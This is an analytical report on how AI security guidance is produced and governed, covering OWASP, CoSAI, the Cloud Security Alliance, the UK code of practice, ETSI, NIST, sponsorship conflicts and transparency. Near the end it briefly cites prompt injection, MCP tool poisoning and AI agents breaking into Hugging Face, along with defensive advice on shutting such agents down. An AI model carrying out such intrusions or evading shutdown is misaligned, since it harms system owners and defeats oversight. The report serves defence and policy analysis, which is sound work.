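Standards work depends on experts who take part in several groups, because few specialists have both the knowledge and the patience for it. Someone who attends every meeting can also spot contradictions before publication. But one person's opinion can look like agreement among several organisations. If the Exchange, ISO/IEC 27090 and the European standard all recommend the same measure, a security manager might take this as three independent endorsements, when the same expert may have proposed it each time.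 Other experts and the national members still had to accept the measure, so the agreement carries some weight, though less than three independent endorsements would.

OWASP also risked losing its influence if van der Veer left. He told the board that liaison status would mean "further steps do not depend on my availability". When the board decided in July 2024 to set up a project to coordinate its links with standards bodies, he asked not to be part of it so that he could concentrate on the technical work, and suggested two other volunteers. Seven months later, however, he was still the one reporting progress to the board and planning the publicity.

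He planned to use that publicity to present OWASP as the practical alternative to standards written in an "ivory tower". But practitioners have biases too. Someone who sells or manages security assessments may honestly believe that companies need more of them. A committee that includes regulators, academics, trade unions and consumer groups is more likely to question that belief than a community of security specialists is.

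### Free text in a paid document

DIN sells the European draft as a download for €149.80. A small software company that wanted to read the full text before commenting might have had to pay that, even though volunteers had made some of the underlying material available for free.

The volunteers' own text, the Exchange, is still free, but buyers must pay for the committee's version, which may one day carry legal weight. Charging for it is objectionable because people shouldn't have to pay to find out how to comply with the law. A company that reads only the Exchange can't know which parts the committee kept.

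In March 2024 the Court of Justice of the EU removed part of this problem by ruling, in a case brought by the campaign group Public.Resource.Org, that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission accepts that it must disclose such standards, but argues that the duty begins only when it cites them in the Official Journal. On that view, the public has no right to read the drafts while comments could still change them.

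### Who can see the committee at work?

Under CEN-CENELEC's rules, working documents should stay within the bodies that cooperate in its work. Under its code of conduct, participants who use information from outside the official minutes must not reveal who else took part or who those people work for. These rules can help people speak frankly and change their minds, but they also make it hard to find out whether a company influenced a requirement that suits its product.

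Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that investigates corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman about this in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, and to make consultants disclose their clients. The Commission replied that it doesn't hold the affiliations, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. It added that releasing preparatory documents would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests.

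The Commission also cited a survey in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. This somewhat weakens the charge that large technology companies dominate the committee. But "independents" could include the consultants whose clients the complainant wanted to know about, and the number of experts from each group doesn't show who wrote the text.

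In a letter to the Commission's president (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*), European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho called these "significant issues" because harmonised standards are part of EU law and can affect fundamental rights. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that in her decision of 25 November 2026 she found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission does review the substance of standards before approving them. She still encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more openness, and made several suggestions.

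Her suggestions don't bind the Commission, and they come too late for anyone who wanted to follow the drafting of the cybersecurity standard. The public record of the Exchange's part in the drafting consists largely of van der Veer's presentations and his emails to the OWASP board. These show how OWASP got access to the committee, what it paid and what it hoped to gain, but not which of its proposals the committee rejected.

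## How else does guidance reach governments and regulators?

Governments can use community guidance without waiting for a standards committee. Officials can cite it in their own advice, ask for comments on a draft, join a group's meetings or invite its specialists to work with them. The UK's code of practice on AI security is the best-documented case, because the government published a draft, an account of the replies and the final text.

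### The UK code and its consultation

In May 2024 the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) sought public comment on twelve draft principles in *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*. DSIT proposed a voluntary code, which it would then take to ETSI as the basis for a global standard.

The UK government's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) reports 123 responses by August, about two-thirds of them from organisations. Of those who answered the question, 80% supported the plan. DSIT changed the text in response to some criticisms. It replaced "data controller" with "data custodian" because respondents objected that the first term already has a meaning in data protection law, and it added a thirteenth principle on disposing of data and models. Many respondents wanted to know how to follow the code, so DSIT commissioned a separate implementation guide.

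DSIT kept the code itself short, partly on the grounds that "a majority" had found the draft detailed enough, although the figure was 45%. Another 32% had not, and the rest didn't know. Because the code is short, most of the community advice is in the guide, which offers examples, rather than in the code's requirements.

The government's account groups the replies by theme. It shows that the consultation changed the code, but not whether OWASP or any other group was responsible for a particular change.

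### An OWASP leader writes the official guide

DSIT gave the job of writing the guide to John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the IT company Kainos and a co-lead of OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications. OWASP listed him as the project's "Standards Lead" nine months before the guide came out. Officials from DSIT and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed each version. According to slides from the NCSC's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Technical Standard*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, also gave technical reviews.

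Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* works through four cases: a chatbot built on another company's LLM, a fraud detector, a company that sells access to its own LLM, and a small organisation that releases an open LLM. It suggests measures and further reading for each provision of the code. Its main reference list includes OWASP's AI Exchange, Top 10 for LLM Applications and list for machine learning. The guide also uses the GenAI Security Project's governance checklist and its guide to setting up an AI security centre.

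Under the guide, an organisation building a chatbot should train its staff on the Top 10, while the makers of the fraud detector should use the AI Exchange, which covers attacks on other kinds of AI. A small organisation can hold a training session whenever a new edition of the Top 10 comes out. A vote among OWASP's volunteers can therefore change what a British shop or council teaches its staff without any official changing the guide.

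OWASP's renumbering also affects the guide. Sotiropoulos refers readers to "LLM03" for supply chain risks, which was correct in January 2025, but LLM03 has meant excessive agency since August 2026.

OWASP (2025) quoted Scott Clinton, the project's other co-lead at the time of the announcement, calling the project's inclusion in the guide "a fantastic validation of our project's strategy". The inclusion is weak as outside validation because another leader of the same project chose the references, although the officials' reviews give it some weight. OWASP disclosed that leader's role in its announcement, and so did the UK government's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), the web page that hosts the guide. But the guide's introduction mentions only his job at Kainos, so someone who receives just the file may not learn of the connection.

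The same OWASP announcement lists "CSA" among the guide's sources. This probably means Singapore's Cyber Security Agency, which Sotiropoulos cites by those initials. Neither the Cloud Security Alliance nor CoSAI is in his main reference list.

### One recommendation, followed through the drafts

One of the guide's examples is a local council whose chatbot handles planning applications. Under provision 2.6 of the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), the council should give the chatbot only the permissions it needs on other systems and assess the risk of each. This provision closely resembles OWASP's advice on excessive agency, but the drafts suggest it came from another source.

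| Date | Text | Relevant content |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | OWASP's first Top 10 for LLM Applications | An entry on excessive agency |
| November 2023 | Guidelines from the NCSC, its US counterpart CISA and other national agencies | Restrictions on the actions an AI component can trigger, including "external AI and non-AI fail-safes if necessary" |
| May 2024 | Draft UK code, provision 2.5 | Only the permissions a system needs, with the same phrase about fail-safes |
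| January 2025 | Final UK code, provision 2.6 | The permission rule, extended to data sources, without the fail-safes |
| January 2025 | Implementation guide | Advice to check the system against OWASP's entry on excessive agency |

The shared phrase is good evidence that DSIT took at least part of the draft provision from NCSC and CISA's *Guidelines for secure AI system development*. DSIT also said in the draft that it had based the code on those guidelines. OWASP's list came out three months before the guidelines and may have influenced them. But the guidelines also invoke least privilege, a principle much older than LLMs, so the agencies did not need to learn it from OWASP.

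OWASP's documented contribution is to the guide, where Sotiropoulos recommends that developers review a chatbot's permissions against OWASP's definition of "Excessive Agency." He also suggests listing every connected system and asking a security specialist what harm the chatbot could do with that access. The council might discover that a chatbot meant to answer questions about applications can also approve them. This is more useful than the rule alone because it helps the council find permissions it granted without thinking.

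### Why counting citations doesn't work

The government listed sources in brackets at the start of most principles in the code. "OWASP 2024" appears in ten of the thirteen lists, so a reader could easily conclude that OWASP shaped most of the document.

The bibliography in the 2024 draft shows that the label refers to the AI Exchange, accessed on 12 January 2024. DSIT had commissioned the security company Mindgard to collect existing recommendations. Mindgard's *Cyber Security for AI Recommendations* describes this work as "collating, reporting, and mapping" them. DSIT then used the results to indicate "crossovers" between its principles and other publications, so the brackets identify documents on similar subjects rather than the sources of the principles.

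Counting citations would be misleading, as the NCSC's guidelines show. They are the acknowledged basis of the code, yet "NCSC 2023" is cited at only seven principles, three fewer than OWASP. The first principle doesn't cite it, even though that principle's draft title, "Raise staff awareness of threats and risks", matches a heading in the guidelines word for word.

Stronger evidence of influence would include a group's dated submission proposing a specific measure, an official draft from before the submission without the measure, a later draft with it, and an explanation from officials of why they added it. The change to "data custodian" comes close, since both drafts and the explanation are public and only the names of the people who asked for it are missing.

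The US government's 2026 request for information on the security of AI agents could provide a test of whether these groups influence federal guidance. If OWASP, CoSAI or the Cloud Security Alliance proposed something new in a reply, and it later appeared in federal guidance, outsiders could compare the two texts. General claims of partnership are much harder to assess. OWASP has said that its GenAI project "actively collaborated" with NIST and with UK government entities, without describing the work. The UK guide supports the claim about UK entities but does not cover what the project did with NIST.

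### From the code to an ETSI standard

DSIT chose ETSI because industry has a key role there, its standards are free and it usually works fast. In April 2025, less than three months after the code came out, ETSI published a 15-page technical specification, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models* (2025).

A full European standard, EN 304 223, followed that December, and ETSI (2026) announced it in January. SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI* (2026) reports that national standards organisations approved it by vote. Going from British code to European standard took eleven months. The CEN-CENELEC cybersecurity standard for the AI Act, by contrast, is still a draft.

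The two standards serve different purposes, however. The Estonian catalogue entry for the European version of ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists "None" under directives or regulations. A company that follows the standard may well have a safer product, but the product is not presumed to meet the AI Act. The standard also covers more than high-risk AI. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) describes it as setting minimum security requirements for everyone in the AI supply chain.

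The government also submitted Sotiropoulos's guide to ETSI, to become a technical report that accompanies the standard. OWASP's advice could therefore reach readers far outside Britain, though as help with meeting the standard's requirements and not as part of them.

The ETSI requirements that David C recommended on the NCSC's behalf began as a British code that the NCSC helped to prepare. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* traces the standard to both that code and the earlier NCSC and CISA guidelines. A measure that appears in the standard, the code and the guidelines therefore doesn't have three independent endorsements.

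### Joint work in the United States

NIST is adapting its general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, for AI. It calls the results "overlays". To make one, its staff select controls from the catalogue, change them to suit a particular technology and add advice on using them. For an email assistant, an overlay might take the general control on least privilege and explain that the assistant should lose its permission to send mail while it reads a stranger's message. (The example is an illustration, not NIST's text.)

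Waters (2025), in *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems*, reported the plan that August. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* lists uses that include generative AI, predictive AI, single agents and multi-agent systems, along with controls for developers. NIST also invited the public to a Slack channel to discuss the work with its lead researchers and comment as it developed.

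NIST's drafting process is unusually open for a government project. A volunteer from OWASP or CoSAI can point out a mistake while NIST's staff are still writing, months before a formal consultation. This makes it easier for outsiders to influence the guidance, but their influence is harder to trace because a remark in a chat channel rarely leaves the kind of record that a signed submission does.

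NIST planned to issue a first public draft early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025, and to take the uses one at a time. At the end of May 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* page still listed only one publication, an earlier classification of attacks on machine learning. The Cloud Security Alliance's *A look at the new AI control frameworks from NIST and CSA* calls the overlays and its own AI Controls Matrix "distinct and complementary". That fairly describes two catalogues on the same subject, but it isn't evidence that either influenced the other.

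CISA's AI cybersecurity collaboration playbook of January 2025 takes a more operational approach, explaining how companies can voluntarily share information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities with the government. That information could eventually improve the community guides too, if it reaches the people who write them.

The November 2023 guidelines are a clearer example of companies helping officials write advice. NCSC and CISA thank seventeen contributors, including Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. OWASP and the Cloud Security Alliance are not among them. CoSAI didn't exist until the following July, when all five of those companies became founding sponsors. Large AI companies could evidently reach these agencies before they had a coalition, so joint work may matter more to smaller firms and volunteers, who have no such access by themselves.

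### Officials in the groups, and Singapore's guidance

Officials also join the groups. A former co-chair of the Cloud Security Alliance's working group on AI controls came from Italy's national cybersecurity agency, and NIST helped found MOSAIC. Officials who take part hear about practical problems early, and the other members learn what a government is likely to accept. But an agency may later recommend a document its own staff helped write. Readers would then need to know about the connection, as they do when an OWASP leader recommends OWASP's work.

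Singapore's guidance went in the opposite direction, from a government to a community author. The country's Cyber Security Agency, one of the partners behind the 2023 guidelines, issued its own *Guidelines on Securing AI Systems* in October 2024, with a companion guide on putting them into practice. Sotiropoulos cites the companion guide's section on planning and design for two provisions of the UK code, one on building systems to withstand attacks and one on keeping an audit trail.

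An official British guide, written by a leader of an international volunteer project, sends its readers to advice from Singapore. Specialists seem to care less than lawyers or procurement staff would about who published a useful page. Like the citations to OWASP, however, this one doesn't show influence, because the two British provisions could have read exactly the same if Singapore had published nothing.

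### What legal force the advice has

None of these texts is a binding rule, and none sets out what a regulator will expect of the companies it supervises.

| Text | Status | Force |
|---|---|---|
| UK code and implementation guide | Published January 2025 | Voluntary advice |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Published December 2025 | Voluntary standard; a buyer can require it by contract |
| NIST's overlays | In development; none on the project's publications list in May 2026 | Optional |
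| CISA's collaboration playbook | Published January 2025 | Voluntary cooperation |
| Singapore's guidelines | Published October 2024 | Voluntary advice |

The UK code applies only to organisations that have chosen to follow it, although many of its provisions use the word "shall" to mark requirements, as a regulation would. Some respondents wanted the government to make the security requirements mandatory immediately. DSIT declined and said it would concentrate on the global standard.

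A voluntary code can become hard for suppliers to avoid if enough buyers require it. Provision 2.7 recommends that organisations check whether their outside suppliers follow the code, and Sotiropoulos suggests asking cloud and LLM providers for evidence. If the council chose to make this evidence a condition of its tender for a planning chatbot, a supplier without it could lose the contract.

Sotiropoulos cites the ICO's guidance beside OWASP's documents, often in the same list, but the ICO's guidance explains data protection law that organisations must obey and the ICO can enforce. A council that ignores the ICO's advice on personal data risks breaking that law, whereas ignoring OWASP's Top 10 is not in itself illegal. A label on each reference would show this difference to busy readers, who could otherwise miss it.

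### Should private groups write public advice?

When a government recommends documents by OWASP's volunteers or CoSAI's sponsors, it gives these unelected groups an authority they couldn't get on their own. Companies can also benefit commercially. Kainos (2025) wrote in the headline of its announcement of the UK guide that the company "leads on" the government's AI security guidance, which is useful publicity for a firm that wants more of this work.

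The British case only partly supports the usual reply, that officials lack the staff and up-to-date knowledge to write such detailed advice alone. DSIT used outside companies for both its survey of existing recommendations and the guide. But the NCSC and its partner agencies had already produced the guidelines behind the code, with help from industry, so government specialists understood the main risks. DSIT seems to have lacked someone to turn dozens of short provisions into worked examples for organisations of different sizes.

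Giving that job to outsiders is fairly safe. The guide states that organisations can meet the code in other ways, so a company that dislikes OWASP's approach can use another. The requirements went through a public consultation and then ETSI's process. The concern would be much stronger if DSIT had let a private group write the provisions or had made one group's list compulsory.

Official review doesn't catch every weakness, though. Sotiropoulos recommends that chatbot developers use input validation "to prevent prompt injection attacks", which is too optimistic, as David C's post for the NCSC made clear less than a year later. Elsewhere in the guide, Sotiropoulos advises developers to warn operators that a document-summarising chatbot may remain vulnerable, but a reader who looked up only the provision on secure design would miss the warning.

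DSIT could reduce these problems with little effort when it next updates the guide. It could state the author's role at OWASP in the introduction, give the edition of every OWASP entry, and name the organisations that asked for a change, if they agree. Correcting the passage on input validation would probably help the council more than any of these.

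## Who pays for the work, and does the money shape it?

Companies that sell AI security pay for much of this guidance, help write it and use it to sell their products. Some bias is likely, but there is little public evidence that a vendor has skewed a document on generative AI in its own favor. The best-documented dispute was over an older OWASP list, and it ended with the contested entries removed.

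### What the money buys

Volunteers wrote the first two editions of the Top 10 for LLM Applications before the OWASP GenAI Security Project had its own sponsorship programme. OWASP (2024) announced one on 19 November 2024, explaining that the OWASP Foundation's support for the project was "limited". All eleven of the first sponsors sold security products or services. OWASP (2025) added nine the following April, and OWASP (2026) added another eight in March 2026. Four more followed in September, though one, F5, was already on the March list.

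According to OWASP's *Become A Sponsor*, a sponsor's logo goes into everything the project produces. Sponsors also get their own web pages, joint webinars and discounts on events. OWASP says the money pays for operations, outreach, education and some research, and that it does not affect governance.

CoSAI offers its sponsors formal power as well as publicity. Its *Join Us* page lists a governing-board seat as a benefit of membership and doesn't limit it to any tier. A firm with fewer than ten employees can apparently get the same board vote for $2,600 a year as a Premier sponsor gets for $70,000. Premier sponsors also get a seat on the technical steering committee.

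The OWASP prices below come from its *Sponsorship Comittment* form. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) price is for one package, described in the *CSA Corporate Membership Agreement* (2026).

| What a company buys | Price per year | Formal role |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP GenAI project, Gold | $22,500–$35,000, by size | None |
| OWASP GenAI project, Silver | $7,500–$15,000, by size | None |
| CoSAI, Premier | $70,000 | Board vote and committee seat |
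| CoSAI, General | $2,600–$31,500, by size | Apparently a board vote |
| CoSAI, academic bodies, trade associations and some public agencies | $1,300 | Apparently a board vote |
| CSA corporate membership | $9,000 | Place in working groups |

CSA's package includes twelve training licences, free use of its automated questionnaire checker and discounted licensing of the AI Controls Matrix. CSA also sells it with the promise of "a seat where the standards get set", although anyone can join the working group on AI controls for free. Cloud Security Alliance's separate *CSA AI Safety Ambassador Program* offers its top tier a seat on a leadership council and a logo in CSA's AI research publications.

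CSA gets most of its revenue from selling services. ProPublica's *Cloud Security Alliance* page, which summarises CSA's tax filings, classes it as a business league and lists revenue of $9.4 million in 2023, about 90% of it from programmes and none from contributions. Civic Intelligence lists revenue of $8.8 million and a loss of about $692,000 for 2024. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *Form 990*, membership brought in $2.2 million in 2019 and certifying people's knowledge of cloud security brought in $1.2 million, together about 63% of revenue. CSA had not yet begun its AI work, so the proportions may have changed.

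OWASP's accounts combine the GenAI project's income with that of other projects. OWASP's *Profit and Loss* (2026) shows total income of $4.6 million in 2025, including $2.0 million from conference sponsors and $501,000 in donations to projects. Project donations rose to $266,000 in the first five months of 2026, from $121,000 in the same months of 2025, according to OWASP's *Management Report* (2026). The GenAI sponsors matter a great deal to their project, but the foundation could probably survive without them.

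### How many authors work for vendors?

OWASP's AI Exchange lists an employer for many of its 83 credited contributors, so outsiders can estimate how many work for vendors. The table below counts contributors by the main business of the first organisation OWASP lists for each. Security companies are those that mainly sell security products, testing, training or advice. The second row includes small firms whose business is unclear, and the last row includes people with no employer listed or only a description such as "Stealth".

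| Type of employer | People | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Security companies | 11 | HiddenLayer, SplxAI, Straiker, Trail of Bits |
| Other technology and consulting firms | 23 | Accenture, IBM, OpenAI, Software Improvement Group |
| Banks, manufacturers and other industries | 7 | BNP Paribas, Capital One, UBS |
| Universities and research institutes | 7 | Fraunhofer, Oak Ridge National Laboratory |
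| No clear employer | 35 | – |

Security companies employ 11 of the 48 people with a clear employer, just under a quarter. Several firms in the second row also sell security work, so up to 34 of the 48, about 70%, could have a commercial interest. Neither figure is precise because 35 employers are unknown. OWASP describes an author group of more than 170 experts, so the page may not name everyone.

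A headcount also gives a small correction the same weight as a year of editing. OWASP credits Venkata Sai Kishore Modalavalasa of Straiker with "massive editor work", while several others only reviewed the draft European standard. OWASP's sponsorship page lists Straiker as the Exchange's only Gold sponsor. It isn't improper for a company to provide both money and a skilled editor, and readers can see both connections. But on the same page, OWASP promises sponsors a chance to help develop "guidelines, standards, and regulations". Volunteers can do this for free, so OWASP should explain what more, if anything, sponsors get.

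### How vendors benefit

Sponsors openly describe how they benefit. Fujitsu's head of security research said in OWASP's March 2026 announcement that the company uses the project's mappings and advice to develop its scanners for LLMs and agents. That is a legitimate use of free guidance, but it also gives Fujitsu a reason to prefer risk categories that a scanner can detect.

Companies also tend to emphasize the parts of the guidance that match what they sell. Securiti, which sells data security, said the 2025 Top 10 "debunks the misconception" that securing generative AI is only about models and prompts. Zenity sells security for agents, and its technology chief responded to the 2026 edition by stressing the need to limit what a fooled agent can access. Both points are sound, and rivals all finding support in the same list suggests that none of them controls it.

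Vendors also get a free entry in a directory that buyers are likely to trust. OWASP's *AI Security Landscape* lists commercial and open-source products, including an application firewall from NeuralTrust, a sponsor. OWASP says the directory is neither comprehensive nor an endorsement. Vendors submit their own entries, and OWASP checks them for accuracy and rejects any that mention competing products. The ban on mentioning competitors stops vendors from attacking each other, but it also leaves buyers without comparisons. The project also publishes criteria for choosing an AI red-teaming supplier while taking money from Cobalt, which sells security testing.

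A company can gain a larger advantage by donating a specification that its product already follows, if that specification becomes a shared standard. OWASP didn't name the donor when it announced the donation of the Agent Control Standard. Naming the donor and any products built on the specification would let readers judge the advantage.

Larger companies have since acquired some of the sponsors. Check Point bought Lakera, CrowdStrike bought Pangea, and SentinelOne bought Prompt Security. OWASP says such deals underline the "foundational role" its frameworks played in shaping the market. The deals show that investors value AI security, but not that OWASP's guidance raised the price. The project does benefit directly, because a sponsor that joins a larger company has to pay the larger company's rate.

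CSA has the most direct financial interest in its guidance, because it earns money from training, licences and certification based on it. A longer or more complicated control catalogue could increase demand for all three, which gives CSA a motive to add controls. Version 1.1 had a net gain of only four controls, which doesn't suggest that CSA acted on that motive.

### The 2017 dispute

The strongest evidence on whether vendors distort OWASP's advice comes from its Top 10 for web applications. The 2017 draft added "insufficient attack protection", an application's inability to detect and block attacks as they happen. TechBeacon's *OWASP's Top Ten update* warned that companies would struggle to comply without outside tools, such as runtime application self-protection (RASP), which blocks attacks from inside a running application.

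Jeff Williams, who later encouraged the first LLM list, then helped lead the web list and was chief technology officer of Contrast Security, which sold RASP. Contrast Security also promoted its products for dealing with the draft's other new risk, poorly protected APIs. Critics said the two entries amounted to "failure to buy a tool", according to slides from a talk on the OWASP (2018) site. Waratek, a competitor, argued that vendors should supply data but shouldn't lead a project that appears to benefit them.

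In *Adding "A7: Insufficient Attack Protection" to the OWASP Top 10*, Williams replied that anyone could take part in the process and that more than twenty vendors sold RASP. He added that free projects such as AppSensor also addressed the problem, and that Contrast gained far more from familiar entries such as SQL injection. These are reasonable answers to the charge of bad faith, but they don't remove the conflict of interest, because a company can profit from both the old entries and the new one.

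The staff member who oversaw OWASP's projects had seen no violation of its rules (OWASP, 2017). Williams and his co-leader Dave Wichers still handed the list over to Andrew van der Stock in late May. Van der Stock brought in others, and the project agreed to always have at least two unrelated leaders. In August the new team promised that developers could deal with every listed issue "without recourse to paid tools or services".

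 OWASP (2017) also reopened the call for data and planned to fill eight places from that data and two from a survey of professionals.

Neither disputed entry made the final list. OWASP (2017) reported that the analysis covered more than 114,000 applications and the survey drew over 500 responses. The survey led to entries on insecure deserialization (unsafe handling of stored or transmitted data) and insufficient logging and monitoring. Van der Stock acknowledged that many people saw the logging entry, too, as a missing control rather than a weakness. But a small team can set up basic logging with free software.

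The episode shows that someone with a product to sell could help lead the drafting of a widely used list without breaking OWASP's rules. It doesn't prove that commercial interests distorted the list, because nobody established that Williams had acted for commercial reasons.

There seems to be no comparable public case involving the LLM list, CoSAI or CSA. Some of the current advice runs against sponsors' interests. Companies that sell prompt filters gain little when OWASP's specialists call prompt injection unresolved and recommend limiting an agent's permissions. But those companies do gain from prompt injection being ranked first on the LLM list, and that ranking depends heavily on practitioners' votes. OWASP could test for bias by comparing the votes of security vendors' employees with everyone else's.

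### Which safeguards have worked?

Open drafts and public criticism were the main checks on commercial influence in 2017. OWASP also published the data behind the list so that anyone could recalculate it. Its global board had intervened earlier, after complaints about vendor neutrality and marketing around a project called Benchmark. OWASP (2016) reported that board members had met the project's leaders and the vendor to express "deep concern", then spent two hours working on a plan. This shows that the board will act on complaints, but not whether the plan succeeded.

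Mixed membership guards against bias best when companies' interests conflict, because rival vendors are poor judges of a claim that benefits all of them. The Google employees who helped edit CoSAI's paper on signing models, for example, had no reason to spare Amazon's signing service from criticism. But the paper's mistaken promise of protection from liability suited nearly every company selling models, and it stayed in.

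There is less evidence of how well the written rules work. OWASP's *Antitrust Policy for Board of Directors* requires directors to disclose conflicts of interest and withdraw from the discussion and vote, but it doesn't cover people who write guides. OWASP's donations policy requires projects to publish a notice that the foundation is "strictly vendor neutral".

 

OWASP places that notice beside the names of supporters. It states the foundation's position but provides no check on what goes into a draft. Open licences are a weak check too, because a critic who published a corrected copy would struggle to find readers.

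### Would the work exist without sponsors?

CoSAI almost certainly wouldn't exist without the companies that founded it. CSA's fees help pay the staff who lead work on its free control catalogue.

The claim is weaker for OWASP, whose volunteers produced two editions of the LLM list before the sponsorship programme began. Many of them probably did some of the work on their employers' time, a subsidy that doesn't appear in any accounts. The project has published much more since 2024, but more volunteers joined over the same period, so it's hard to tell how much the money contributed.

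In 2025 the OWASP Foundation received about $501,000 in project donations and recorded $263,000 in project expenses, which suggests that its projects are at least as short of skilled people's time as they are of money. The difference isn't simply a surplus, because the expenses exclude staff costs and some of the donations may have been for later years.

### Who is missing?

Companies that buy AI security are much less represented than those that sell it. CoSAI's *Coalition for Secure AI Marks First Anniversary* (2025) named eleven Premier sponsors. Five were security companies, four sold AI models, chips or cloud services, and one was the consultancy EY. Only PayPal was mainly a customer. None of the AI Exchange's contributors lists a hospital, consumer group or regulator as an employer.

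Of the 65 Exchange contributors who give a country, 27 are in the United States and only eight are in India, Nigeria, Turkey or Brazil. Both contributors in Nigeria helped review the draft European standard, so people in poorer countries are helping to improve rules written for richer ones. With so few contributors from these countries, the guides could easily miss local problems, such as a filter that catches malicious instructions in English but not in Yoruba.

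Lower fees would help only a little. CoSAI gives national agencies from developing economies its $1,300 rate, but a company in Lagos pays the same as one of equal size in London. OWASP's *Partnership Opportunities* page offers regional and startup pricing of $2,000 for a corporate package that normally costs $5,000. Taking part in technical work is already free in both groups, and the bigger obstacle for a small firm or an independent researcher is the unpaid time it takes. Sponsorship could pay for some of that time. One $35,000 Gold fee would cover $500 each for seventy outside reviewers.

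## Is the guidance used, is it current, and does it make systems safer?

Many security staff read this guidance, and the community groups usually publish it well before formal standards bodies publish theirs. Nobody yet knows whether it makes systems safer, because no published study seems to have compared systems whose builders followed it with those whose builders didn't.

### Who uses the guidance?

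People downloaded the 2026 edition of the Top 10 for LLM Applications more than 10,000 times in its first 48 hours, according to OWASP. That is a lot for a 122-page security document, but downloads don't measure how many people follow the guidance. Many of those copies probably went unread, and a developer who reads a summary on a supplier's website may follow the advice without downloading anything.

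The project's membership figure is even weaker evidence, because OWASP counts its 30,000 "members" on LinkedIn. OWASP reported more than 25,000 in March 2026, so the audience grew by about a fifth in six months. It is unknown how many of those people changed a system because of the guidance.

Suppliers and researchers have adopted the list's headings. Meiri's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* (2026), published on the internet company Akamai's website eleven days after the date on the 2026 edition, explains the list's new order and presents Akamai's firewall for AI. *Benchmarking LLAMA Model Security Against OWASP Top 10 For LLM Applications* (2026) tested five Llama models and five versions of Llama Guard, a model that screens text for danger, with 100 hostile prompts, ten for each OWASP category. Shared headings make such results easier to compare, but ten prompts are too few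 to show that a model resists a whole category of attack. Prompts also can't test much of the supply chain entry, which concerns where a model or software package came from.

There is very little evidence on which documents organisations choose to follow. A poll of AI security frameworks on Gartner's page *OWASP top 10 for LLMs* gives NIST's AI Risk Management Framework 50% and CSA's MAESTRO 20%. OWASP's AI security guide, Google's Secure AI Framework and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, have 10% each. The page does not show the question or the number of voters beside those figures, which could come from as few as ten people.

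In a better-documented poll on the same page, 169 participants chose the risks that most concerned them from OWASP's 2023 list. Insecure output handling came first with 40%, and prompt injection came seventh with 13%. These voters knew of the list, but they disagreed with OWASP, which had ranked prompt injection first.

Other surveys cover practices rather than frameworks. Only 17% of organisations in a Check Point survey had broadly deployed controls such as input validation, output filtering and authorisation for tools, according to TechInformed's *AI security plans outpace enterprise controls, report finds*. The survey also found that 56% had no formal process for security-testing their generative AI applications, or tested them only occasionally. Check Point sells products for this problem, so it benefits from alarming figures. But if the figures are even roughly right, most companies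 haven't done what OWASP has recommended since 2023.

Google commissioned a survey from the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) in which 52% of respondents named data exposure as their top security concern, against 12% for tampering with models and 10% for data poisoning. CSA took this as a sign that companies were extending old privacy and governance frameworks to cover new threats. But the answers may be sensible, since a company that rents someone else's model has more control over its own data than over how the model was trained.

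The training organisation SANS Institute (2026) surveyed 536 cybersecurity and IT professionals and concluded that security teams had adopted AI faster than they could govern it. Like Check Point, SANS has a commercial interest in companies feeling unprepared. None of these surveys shows how many organisations follow OWASP, CoSAI or CSA guidance. A useful survey would list the documents and have respondents identify the specific measures they took from each, with an example.

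### How quickly does the advice appear?

The table shows how long the community groups and the formal standards bodies took to respond to four developments. The community documents it lists are early and fairly substantial, but shorter advice may have appeared before them.

| Development | Date | Community guidance | Formal standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection gets its name | September 2022 | OWASP's first Top 10, August 2023 (11 months) | ISO/IEC 27090, October 2026 (about 4 years) |
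| Mass-market LLM chatbots | November 2022 | The same list (9 months) | ETSI's baseline requirements, April 2025 (29 months) |
| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | November 2024 | CoSAI's MCP paper, early 2026 (over a year) | None apparent |
| AI agents break into Hugging Face | July 2026 | CSA's briefing, 28 July (12 days after the first disclosure) | None apparent |

The groups were slowest with MCP. In July 2025, OWASP's round-up of recent incidents included an attack on GPT-4.1 through tool poisoning, which CoSAI later described as one of the dangers of MCP (OWASP, 2025). CoSAI's full paper came about half a year after the round-up. OWASP's guide to building MCP servers dates from 16 February 2026, according to *OWASP*, an anonymous page on ai-era.pages.dev and therefore a weak source. By then, developers had been connecting agents to company databases for more than a year, and many would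 have had to rebuild those connections to follow the advice.

A formal standard can be out of date when it appears. ISO/IEC 27090 came out three months after the Hugging Face break-in, the year's most discussed AI security incident. According to IsecT's page on *ISO/IEC 27090*, the standard's scope excludes "robot wars", in which AI systems attack other AI systems. The committee can hardly be blamed, since it had to settle the scope long before anyone had seen such an attack. But a company that bought the standard in October to prepare for a similar attack would find that it concentrates on other dangers.

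CSA responded to the same incident within days. On 23 July nearly 700 security chiefs joined a CSA-led call, and five days later the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) released a briefing with contributions from more than 50 of them. It drew on a firsthand account from Hugging Face's response team. The briefing groups its advice by urgency. Within a week, companies should block outgoing connections by default for their riskiest agents and set up an independent way to shut them down. Within a month, they should test whether they can recover quickly from clean copies of their systems, and within three months, they should rehearse an attack by an autonomous agent.

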